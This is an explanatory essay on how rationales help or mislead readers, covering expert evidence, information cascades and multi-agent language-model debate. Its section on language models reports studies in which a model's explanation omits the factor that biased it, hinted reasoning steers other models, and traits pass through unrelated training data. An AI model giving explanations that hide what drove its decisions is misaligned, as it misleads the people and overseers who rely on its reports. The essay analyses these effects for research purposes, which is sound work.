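With many experts, let ρ be the share of each expert's evidence that any one other expert also has. To an ideal reader, the bare beliefs of t experts are worth as much as those of

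t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ)

independent experts. If ρ is 0.25, ten experts are worth 3.1 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than 4. What rationales add depends on how the overlaps are arranged. If all ten experts share the same background evidence, rationales let the reader count it once and add everyone's own evidence in full, which makes them worth 0.25 + 10 × 0.75, or 7.75 independent experts. If each expert instead has a quarter less new evidence than the one before, they are worth only 3.8. These gains are for a reader who already makes the right allowance for average overlap. A naive reader who counted the bare beliefs as ten independent experts would also be far too confident.

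### Paying for reasons, and getting the wrong ones

Writing a rationale takes effort, and an expert whose word everyone accepts has no reason to make it. The payment scheme in *Tell Me Why* therefore adds a supervisor, who reads the experts' reports one after another and states a probability after each. The supervisor earns more for accurate probabilities. Each expert receives

a × (log of the probability given to the truth after her report − log of the probability given to it before)

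where a sets the size of the payments. An expert who correctly moves the supervisor from 50 to 70 per cent can expect 0.082 × a on average. The supervisor also announces in advance that he will ignore any report without a rationale, so its writer earns nothing. If a is large enough to cover the effort of writing, giving an honest belief and an honest rationale is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can gain by doing something else.

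These benefits depend on people giving the right pieces of evidence in their rationales. Suppose a reader is 84 per cent confident in A because a first doctor has reported a test and a scan that both favour it. The reader then reads a second doctor's note and counts every item that seems new as another independent piece of evidence, right 70 per cent of the time.

| What the second doctor had | What she cites | Reader's confidence | Justified confidence |
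|---|---|---|---|
| A new examination favouring A | The examination | 93% | 93% |
| Only the same test | The test, worded as a separate finding | 93% | 84% |
| Only the first doctor's recommendation | A supporting sign she found after a long search | 93% | little more than 84% |
| A new examination favouring A | The scan already in the file | 84% | 93% |

In the second row, a reader who had seen only the second doctor's recommendation and knew it rested on the same test would have stayed at 84 per cent. In the last row, the reader discards her note as a repetition and so leaves out the evidence from her examination.

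The payment scheme discourages some of these errors. A doctor who knowingly presents an old test as a new one loses money on average, because she raises the supervisor's estimate to 93 per cent when she knows that 84 is right. The scheme doesn't deter a doctor who has forgotten where her evidence came from or who believes her own rationalization.

It also does not penalize a false rationale that supports an honest belief. Suppose the second doctor's examination justifies a probability of 93 per cent, but she cites a blood result instead. The supervisor still moves to the right probability, and she is paid the same as if she had given the true reason. The false rationale does harm when a third doctor who knows about the same examination reads the file. She doesn't find the examination there, so she counts it as new evidence and reaches 97 per cent, although the evidence still justifies only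 93.

The researchers acknowledge this gap and, to address it, suggest also paying experts based on how accurate the supervisor later is, since false rationales would reduce that accuracy. This would give an expert a reason to report her real evidence, but she can do so only if she knows what it was, and people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments often did not know what had influenced them. The paper is purely theoretical, and the researchers name experiments as the next step.

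## Rationales passed between language models

One language model often reads what another has written. A bank might have one model assess a loan application and a second review the decision, and some programs have several models discuss a question before answering. If a factor biases the first model's answer but the model's rationale omits it, the rationale may pass the bias to a model that never saw the factor.

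In a loan example from Arcuschin and colleagues, religion swayed Claude Sonnet 4's decision without appearing in its explanation. Suppose the bank deletes all personal details before a second model reviews the file. The second model reads the income, the debts and Claude's financial argument for its decision. The figures are correct, and nothing in the file points to religion. If the argument persuades the second model, the applicant's religion has influenced its review, even though the bank deleted the personal details to prevent this.

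Information that such biases exist helps the second model little, because it cannot identify which rationales they affect. Suppose a hidden cue decides the first model's answer in one case in ten, and the model is right 50 per cent of the time in those cases and 70 per cent of the time in the rest. A Bayesian reader who could not identify the affected cases would give every answer a 68 per cent chance of being right. If the rationales mentioned the cue, the reader could give the unaffected answers a 70 per cent chance and ignore the others.

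A model can pick up another model's bias by reading the other model's text along with a question, or by training on its outputs. Reading affects only the answer at hand, while training changes the model and so can affect every later answer.

### Reading a slanted argument

Zaman and Srivastava found that text a model wrote with a hint in its prompt that it didn't mention could still steer a model after they removed the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses a similar test to show where in the text this influence builds up. The researchers copy longer and longer parts of such a text into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue each one many times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.

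Across 40 exam questions, hinted answers became more common as the researchers copied more of the text, usually gradually rather than at any one sentence. They conclude that a hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to recheck a step. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Someone who checked such a text sentence by sentence might find nothing wrong, because the bias is in which sentences the model chose to write.

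*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) adapts the test to medical questions. It uses only questions where the cue raised the frequency of the suggested answer by more than 20 percentage points, across ten attempts with the cue and ten without, which makes it less likely that the model switched its answer by chance.

In all three tests, the same model appears to write and receive the text. Experiments that give the text to a different model, again without the cue, are hard to find and may not exist. Each step in the loan example is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

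The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one model argues for an answer that the researchers chose. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another. The persuading model argued for a particular wrong option on exam questions that the reading model had answered correctly. Some of the seven models were reasoning models, and the researchers could send their thinking along with the argument, leave it out or replace it.

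| What the reader received besides the argument | Adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Filler alone produced about four fifths of the gain, so the thinking may have persuaded mostly through its length. Content still mattered when it didn't fit the argument. Another model's thinking, which presumably favoured a different answer, made the argument less persuasive than no thinking.

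Zhao and colleagues studied only attempts to talk a model out of a right answer, so these rates don't measure whether shared thinking also helps models adopt right answers. The right answer was always option A and the wrong one option D. Swapping them changed the rates but not the pattern across models. Readers that wrote out their own thinking first adopted wrong answers 10.4 points less often when the persuader shared its thinking, and 3.4 points less often when it did not.

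An argument can become less persuasive when another model retells it. Qwen3-32B persuaded a small Hunyuan model directly in 54.2 per cent of attempts, but when Llama-3-8B read the argument and passed it on in its own words, the rate fell to 19.6 per cent. On questions of opinion, however, one argument became slightly more persuasive after Llama retold it, with the rate rising from 63.9 to 65.5 per cent.

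### Training on another model's outputs

A model trained on loan applications that include religious details, along with Claude's decisions on them, can learn Claude's religious bias directly. If the data also include Claude's explanations, the new model may learn to justify its decisions in financial terms. Deleting the religious details would make the bias harder to learn, but one result suggests that a trait can pass between models through data unrelated to it.

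Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat. There are no references to cats in the numbers, so a person who read them would find nothing to remove.

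The effect depends on the models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it with a small Qwen model. Another group found it with a small Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues generally did not find it when the teacher and student started from different base models. A bank that bought its two models from different companies would therefore face less risk from this route.

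*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* goes further and attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the original network. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so the paper concentrates on open models, and its explanation may or may not apply to the GPT results. A fondness for cats that comes from an explicit instruction is also a much stronger trait than a preference of a few percentage points in loan decisions.

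### What moves a model that reads its peers

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's responses and revise their answers over several rounds. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how these messages change the answers of the models that read them. Three copies of the same model debated each of 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and whether to refuse a request, for three rounds. In a matched condition called *reflection*, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses, which separates the effect of the messages from the effect of extra thinking. The experiment used three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

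To measure influence, they compared the probability a model gave to its own previous answer, X, with the probability it gave to Y, the answer of a peer who disagreed. Their measure is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

This is the natural logarithm of the odds of Y against X, measured in *logits*. Adding to m multiplies the odds, as a likelihood ratio does in Bayes' rule.

On Qwen, a message containing only the peer's answer raised m by 0.59 logits, which multiplied the odds of Y by 1.8. A message containing only the peer's reasoning raised m by 1.31 logits, which multiplied the odds by 3.7, and the full message raised it by 1.95. A model that started out giving Y a 20 per cent chance against X would move to 31 per cent after the bare answer, 48 per cent after the reasoning and 64 per cent after the full message. Reasoning accounted for 69 per cent of the sum of the two separate effects on Qwen and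 60 per cent on Gemma.

These figures may overstate how persuasive the arguments themselves were. The researchers deleted the line with the final answer to make a reasoning-only message, but the remaining text could still name the answer or make it obvious. Reasoning is also much longer than a bare answer, and length alone was persuasive in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Reasoning would be useful if it moved models further when the peer was right than when it was wrong, but the averages don't show whether it did.

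The models gave different weight to identical text depending on who had supposedly written it. When the researchers swapped the labels so that a peer's response appeared as the model's own earlier response, the odds shifted in its favour by a factor of 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt made almost no difference. Tests that copy reasoning into a new prompt have the model continue the text as if it were its own, so they may overstate how much the same text would sway a model that knows it came from elsewhere.

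Models also moved 0.56 to 1.91 logits further towards a peer described as having a strong record on similar questions than towards one described as having a poor record. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public added only 0.01 to 0.79 logits, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. A track record is sensible to consider, but the models could not check it.

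Even meaningless labels can change a model's answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer given by seven peers. With no labels, the models switched to it in 13.3 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 16.4 per cent when the model and its peers were all in "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2 per cent when the peers were in "Group Green" instead. Averaged over three kinds of grouping, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7 per cent of the time, but this increased to 21.4 per cent when a member of the other group gave the right answer. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate without labels to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the group effects. Naming sources may help readers avoid counting the same evidence twice, but it can also give a model irrelevant grounds for accepting or rejecting an answer.

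### Answers that come before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning a model writes after reading its peers' responses is what changes its answer. They forced each model to answer before it had written any reasoning. For cases where the model's eventual answer differed from its previous one, they measured how often the forced answer already matched the eventual one. The table gives these rates, along with two results for the whole group.

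| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers already fixed, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changed answers already fixed, reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy, debate compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

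In roughly half to two thirds of the changes during debate, then, the model wrote its reasoning for an answer it would already have given. This fits the definition of post-hoc rationalization, although a good argument in a peer's message may have caused the change. The next reader might mistake the new rationale for a fresh argument when it restates one already made in the debate.

The researchers also replaced the reasoning before Qwen's forced answer with other text. Neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection intact. Reasoning about an unrelated question shrank it from 43.0 points to 4.6, which the researchers take as evidence that the effect depends on more than the presence of reasoning-like text. But the gap narrowed mainly because the figure for reflection rose from 22.3 to 48.0 per cent. The unrelated text may simply have made the model less likely to keep its old answer,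 so this result is hard to interpret.

The researchers also tested how the peers' messages influence each model internally. They blocked *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text, from reaching those messages. This removed all of the messages' effect in Llama and Gemma but only 80 per cent in Qwen, which has a second mechanism for carrying information forward. Examining attention alone would therefore miss about a fifth of the peer influence in Qwen.

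### Three agents, one opinion

Debate was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' first answers. On Qwen, accuracy rose from 88.0 to 89.2 per cent, and the gain on Llama could be due to chance. Unanimous errors increased by more than accuracy did. After debate, the Qwen group answered 10.8 per cent of questions incorrectly, and all three agents gave the same wrong answer on 9.8 per cent of all questions. A user who treated disagreement as a warning would have been warned of only about one error in eleven.

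Debate mostly spread the answer that already had more support. When the first answers split two to one and the group later agreed, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. When that majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended up unanimous on its answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama without communication.

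Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. Let ρ be the correlation between the agents' results. It is 0 if one agent's success says nothing about another's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If v is the variance of one agent's results, the average of three agents has variance v(1 + 2ρ)/3, while the average of n independent agents has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

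n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The formula is the same as the earlier one for experts with overlapping evidence, except that ρ measures how strongly the agents' errors are correlated. Three agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent voters.

A longer experiment used questions on which the first answers had differed. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents. By the formula, the correlations were 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 with reflection. On the full set of questions with reference answers, three rounds of debate reduced the equivalent number of independent voters to 1.07 for every model.

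A debate can succeed and still leave a low number of effective voters, because three agents that pooled all their knowledge and reached the best possible answer would also be right or wrong together. Debate should be judged by whether the agents' shared opinion is better than a vote on their first answers, and here it was better by about a point at most. Three agreeing rationales after such a debate should therefore count as one opinion, roughly as reliable as the original vote.

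Batra and colleagues did not test larger or closed models. They used one set of English-language questions and one form of debate, in which all three agents see each other's responses. They do not claim that effects of the same size would appear elsewhere. Some reference answers describe expected behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, so "accuracy" in this study covers more than facts.

### When discussion beats a vote

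*Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi, Zhu and Li, formally compares debate with majority voting. According to Batra and colleagues, it shows that voting produces most of the gains reported for debate, and that debate alone does not raise the expected number of right answers. Suppose three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently. If each copies a randomly chosen peer, they are still each right 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote on their first answers is right 78.4 per cent of the time, and if all three adopt the majority's answer, they do exactly as well. To do better than the vote, agents must give up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

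Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, ask when a few agents with the right answer can win over a group that is wrong. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability c and repeats the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its own with probability a. Agents that speak openly may reconsider when they see others disagree, and γ measures how much more often this leads them to the right answer than to the wrong one. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by

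1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

so the minority grows only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, c* is about 0.55. The minority grows by 27 per cent a round if agents hide their disagreement 30 per cent of the time, but shrinks by 17 per cent if they hide it 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers estimated these rates in nine language models by comparing what each agent said in discussion with its answer to a separate private query. They gave the agents different clues, as in the hidden profiles used with human groups. In three of the four sets of tasks, discussion helped less the further c rose above c*. Forcing agents to always repeat the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion.

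Discussion produced large gains on HiddenBench, a set of tasks where each private clue ruled out one option and so gave its holder a clear reason to object. Gains were small on a set of medical cases where most private clues were neutral, and on multi-step questions where each clue covered only one step.

The formula for c* does not account for the evidence that agents exchange, which affected the results. Groups that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than predicted, and these recoveries happened when hidden clues entered the discussion. Eloquence cannot explain them, because agents could send only a recommendation and at most one clue per round. Models that reason before answering tended to share clues that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

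Mansuri and colleagues also cite three studies from 2024, led by Du, Liang and Chen, in which discussion outperformed single models or voting, and three others that found no effect. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in how much the agents hide disagreement. Differences in what the agents know may matter just as much. Batra and colleagues' agents were copies of one model reading the same question, so they had little private evidence to exchange beyond the chance variation in their first answers. Agents with different clues had more to exchange, and the same may be true of agents built on different models, like those Chen and colleagues used.

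Copies of one model can still help each other if one finds an argument that the others can check. On Qwen, debate beat voting by 15 points on a group of questions drawn from advanced exams and competition mathematics. Across all the knowledge questions, which include that group, debate's advantage was only 1.1 points, so the larger figure needs confirmation.

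## When rationales leave a chain of decision-makers worse off than actions alone

On average, a rationale cannot hurt an ideal reader who decides alone. But in a chain of decision-makers, they can do harm in at least three ways. Followers may write as if they had evidence of their own, true information may stop people from acting on their private signals, and having to give reasons may change what people decide.

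### Followers who write as if they had their own evidence

Recall the cascade that begins once one action is two signals ahead. With signals that are right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that it settles on the wrong action is

0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.155

The odds that the crowd is right are therefore 49:9, or 5.4 to 1, however many people join.

Now a specialist arrives with a test that is right 95 per cent of the time, which carries odds of 19 to 1. She follows the test even if it contradicts the crowd, so she is right 95 per cent of the time. Later agents who know how good her test is copy her and are right just as often. Even if they don't know, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that going against a crowd can show that someone has strong evidence.

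Suppose instead that every follower writes a note presenting her choice as the result of her own test. A naive specialist counts each note as a new signal and multiplies the odds by 7/3 for each one.

| People who have chosen the same action | Justified odds that they are right | Odds if every note counts as new evidence | What the specialist follows if her test disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | Her test |
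| 3 | 5.4 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 | Her test |
| 4 | 5.4 to 1 | 29.6 to 1 | The crowd |
| 10 | 5.4 to 1 | about 4,800 to 1 | The crowd |

Once four people have chosen the same action, she follows them whatever her test shows. Her accuracy falls from 95 to 84.5 per cent, and she would have done better not to open the file. Naive agents who come after her lose as much accuracy, because she no longer corrects the crowd's mistakes.

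Until she arrives, the notes do no damage, because everyone else would have followed the crowd anyway.

If followers admitted in their notes that they had copied, and also reported their own test results, readers would avoid this overcounting and see the signals that copying hides. If the crowd is wrong, about 70 per cent of its followers will have a contrary test to report. A reader who followed the majority of 21 honestly reported tests would be right 97 per cent of the time.

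### Readers who are naive about actions too

The loss of 10.5 points assumes that the specialist treats every note as independent evidence but recognizes that bare actions may not be. If she also treated every bare action as independent evidence, she would reach odds of 29.6 to 1 without any notes. She would be right 84.5 per cent of the time with or without them, so the rationales would cause no loss.

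Eyster and Rabin (2010) study people who interpret actions naively, assuming that each predecessor acted only on a private signal and forgetting that predecessors also learned from those before them. If 100 people choose the same restaurant one after another, a rational observer infers two signals in its favour, while a naive observer infers 100.

The error is worse when people state exactly how confident they are. An ideal reader then needs only the latest person's stated confidence, which already includes all the earlier evidence. A naive reader adds up everyone's confidence, so the third person counts the first signal twice, the fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. In general, the log odds of person t are

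Σ 2^(t−1−i) × (log odds from signal i) + (log odds from signal t)

where the sum covers everyone before her.

Suppose evidence can be of any strength, but the first six people each happen to receive a signal with odds of 7 to 3. The table measures confidence in units of one such signal, with positive numbers favouring A.

| Person | Her signal favours | Justified lead for A | Naive lead for A |
|---|---|---|---|
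| 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | B | −1 | 8 |
| 6 | B | −2 | 16 |

The sixth person puts the odds in favour of A at more than 770,000 to 1, although the evidence favours B by 5.4 to 1. More signals of this strength for B would not correct the error, because the naive lead for A doubles with each person.

In a simulation by Eyster and Rabin in which the strength of evidence varied, about 11 per cent of naive people in tenth place gave the true state a probability of 5 per cent or less. Only 0.2 per cent of ideal reasoners did. Bayes' rule itself limits how often an ideal reasoner can be confidently wrong. If two states are equally likely at the start, the probability of believing the false one with confidence q or more is at most

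(1 − q) / q

which is about 1 per cent when q is 99 per cent. Naive reasoners have no such limit. Eyster and Rabin prove that they almost always end up certain of something, sometimes of the wrong thing. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in this proof and repaired it without changing the conclusion.

Whether naive people would be better off observing no one depends on how heavily large errors are penalized. With a squared penalty, the naive crowd in the simulation loses about 0.11 per person in the long run, while someone who knows nothing and always answers "50 per cent" loses 0.25. With a fourth-power penalty, which punishes large errors more heavily relative to small ones, the crowd still loses 0.11 but the ignorant person loses only 0.06. Observing others can do harm even without such a penalty when the same three people take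 turns indefinitely and receive new evidence each time. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, but by reading each other naively, all three can become certain of a falsehood.

Two details of the model suggest safeguards. If each person sees only the confidence of the person immediately before her, naive people reason correctly, because each signal reaches them only once. Naive people also don't overcount evidence they know everyone shares. Writing "I relied on the published guideline" would therefore prevent overcounting if the reader knows the guideline.

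Experimental evidence is mixed on how naively people interpret bare actions. Eyster and Rabin cite Georg Weizsäcker's analysis of 13 datasets, in which people followed their predecessors far less than they should have. But Weizsäcker and Dorothea Kübler also found that longer cascades were more stable, as one would expect if people grow more confident with every imitator. Participants in the experiment by Çelen and colleagues agreed with advice much more often than with actions, so words may well have more influence than the choices behind them, although the advice contained no reasons. A direct test would have followers in a cascade write notes, and compare how newcomers who are well informed respond to the notes and to the bare actions.

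Readers can also be too suspicious. In a model by Aislinn Bohren that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, some agents act without seeing anyone else. The others can become sure of the wrong conclusion if they greatly underestimate how much copying goes on, but if they greatly overestimate it, they keep changing their minds instead of settling on the truth. A warning that everyone copies could do harm if it made readers ignore people who had their own evidence.

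### When true information makes actions less revealing

Noisy public information can harm later agents even if everyone reasons perfectly. In *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, Cao and Hirshleifer (2002) show that people can make worse decisions on average when they can see how earlier choices turned out. In their example, farmers choose in turn between two crops. The new crop is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 + ε, where ε is small. The familiar crop is equally likely to be worth 1 + ε or 1 − ε. Each farmer has a private test of the new crop that is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone sees which crops the others plant. The new crop takes years to pay, so nobody learns its value in time.

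If harvests of the familiar crop are also private, a farmer whose test is favourable plants the new crop when the earlier evidence is balanced, and everyone after her copies her. Two unfavourable tests in a row start a cascade on the familiar crop. An unfavourable test followed by a favourable one leaves the next farmer with balanced evidence, as the first farmer had. By Cao and Hirshleifer's formulas, farmers far down the line choose the better crop 75.3 per cent of the time.

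Now suppose everyone sees the familiar crop's harvest immediately. The first farmer has an unfavourable test, plants the familiar crop and harvests 1 + ε. The second has a favourable test, which cancels the first test, so she expects 1 + ε/2 from the new crop. Without seeing the harvest, she would have expected only 1 from the familiar crop and planted the new one, which would have revealed her test result. Because she has seen the harvest, she plants the familiar crop whatever her test result. She gains ε/2, but everyone after her loses her evidence, and their accuracy falls to 72.7 per cent.

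Showing the harvest one step later restores accuracy to 75.3 per cent, because the second farmer has already acted on her test. Average earnings are then slightly higher than if nobody saw any harvests. *Taking the road less traveled by* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011), the published version of the paper, still concludes that communication can reduce average accuracy and welfare. The example shows only that this is possible, and the loss in it is under 3 points.

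Sharing the evidence behind choices improves results in Cao and Hirshleifer's model, where each agent sees all earlier actions and also learns the private signal of the person just before. When signals are right 70 per cent of the time, this raises the share of cascades that settle on the right action from 84.5 to 90.7 per cent. Wrong cascades still occur and can last forever, because each signal reaches only the next agent.

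Even a true rationale can leave later decision-makers worse off. Suppose Ann's test is right either 72 or 66 per cent of the time, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Everyone else's test is right 70 per cent of the time. If Ann gives no reasons, Bob treats her choice as 69 per cent reliable and follows his own test, so his choice reveals his result to those after him. Decision-makers far down the line are then right 80.4 per cent of the time.

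Suppose Ann truthfully notes how good her test is. When it is the better one, Bob copies her, as does everyone after him, and each is right 72 per cent of the time. When it is the worse one, Bob follows his own test, and late agents are right 79.6 per cent of the time. On average, her note raises Bob's accuracy from 70 to 71 per cent but lowers late agents' accuracy from 80.4 to 75.8 per cent, even though the note is faithful and informative and every reader uses it correctly. The loss would disappear if Bob and those after him also recorded the tests they had overridden.

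Bikhchandani and colleagues call this general pattern the principle of countervailing adjustment. One remedy is to let the best-informed person act later. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts use a similar order today. A hospital could likewise ask junior doctors to record a recommendation before they read the consultant's reasons.

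A chain may also gain less from rationales if agents must pay to learn them. In another of Cao and Hirshleifer's models, an agent can pay a small fee to learn everything her predecessor knows. If the fee were zero, agents could pass all the evidence down the chain, and late agents would choose correctly. With any positive fee, someone eventually decides it isn't worth paying and copies the last action, and everyone afterwards does the same. The loss of accuracy does not approach zero as the fee does. This removes much of the benefit of sharing reasons, though it does not by itself leave the chain worse off than with actions alone.

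### Having to justify a decision changes it

The proof that a rationale cannot make an ideal reader worse off assumes the action is fixed, so it does not apply when having to give reasons changes the action. Suppose a doctor has a laboratory result that is right 70 per cent of the time and a bedside impression that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two err independently. She can cite the laboratory result but cannot put the impression into words. She would follow the impression if she did not have to explain herself, but if she must give a reason, she may follow the laboratory result and truthfully say so, which lowers her accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent.

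Her colleague loses even more. Suppose he can look up the laboratory result and has his own test, which is also right 70 per cent of the time. Her unexplained choice reveals her impression, and by combining it with the two test results he can be right about 83 per cent of the time. If she justifies her choice, it only repeats the laboratory result, so he is right 70 per cent of the time.

Psychologists have found that people favour options that are easy to defend. In 1989 Itamar Simonson studied the *attraction effect*, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of two others makes people more likely to choose the one that beats it, and the *compromise effect*, in which an option gains support by becoming the middle one. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. Shane Frederick and others reported in 2014 that the attraction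 effect appears mainly when numbers describe the options and often vanishes with pictures, but they did not test whether justification strengthens it.

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky proposed in 1993 that people often choose by looking for reasons. In one of their examples, participants decided a custody case between an average parent and one with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks. Of those asked who should receive custody, 64 per cent chose the second parent, as did 55 per cent of those asked who should be denied it. The researchers' explanation was that people look for reasons to award custody when asked the first question and reasons to deny it when asked the second. A much larger replication by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018 found a small effect in the opposite direction.

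In an experiment published in 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams. The average correlation with expert ratings was 0.55 among students who only rated the jams and 0.11 among those who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people asked for reasons focus on features that are easy to describe and then change their preferences to match. The sample was small, and students may reasonably disagree with experts about jam. Wilson and others later found that students who gave reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it a few weeks afterwards. That supports the idea, but it comes from the same research group and also concerns taste, whereas a doctor's choice between treatments may depend more on facts she can state.

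Knowing that one will have to justify a decision can also improve it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking only when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reach their decisions, and entitled to ask. People tend to shift towards the audience's views when they know them, and to defend a decision they have already made when they have to justify it. Asking people for a rationale after they decide is therefore unlikely to improve the decision.

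The economist Andrea Prat described a related danger in 2005. In his model, an expert cares about her reputation for ability, and an employer may see what she does, how it turns out, or both. If the employer sees her action, the expert may ignore a useful private signal and do what people expect an able expert to do. This makes her decisions worse and her ability harder to judge. Seeing the consequences does not create this incentive.

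Prat's model covers visible actions, not written reasons, but the same incentive could arise if employers judge experts by how sensible their rationales sound. That possibility is compatible with Lerner and Tetlock's advice to hold people accountable for how they decide, because their advice assumes an audience whose views are unknown, whereas Prat's expert knows what the employer expects to see.

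### Conditions for help and harm

The table compares rationales with actions alone. Except in the last row, the figures come from the worked examples, so they show the direction of each effect but not its likely size in practice.

| Condition | Effect of rationales | Accuracy with actions alone | Accuracy with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports her own signal, including any she overrode, and readers count each once | Help | 84.5% | 97% after 21 reports |
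| Each agent learns only her immediate predecessor's signal | Help | 84.5% | 90.7% |
| Followers pose as independent, and a specialist who knows this reads their notes | Neutral | 95% | 95% |
| Followers pose as independent, and the specialist is naive about notes but not about actions | Harm | 95% | 84.5% |
| Followers pose as independent, and the specialist is naive about both | Neutral | 84.5% | 84.5% |
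| An early writer reveals how good her evidence is, and followers do not report what they overrode | Help the next agent, harm later ones | 70% next, 80.4% later | 71% next, 75.8% later |
| The writer's best evidence is hard to put into words, and she chooses what she can defend | Harm | 80% | 70% |
| Writers know in advance that they must explain themselves to an informed audience whose views they do not know | Probably help | no figure | no figure |
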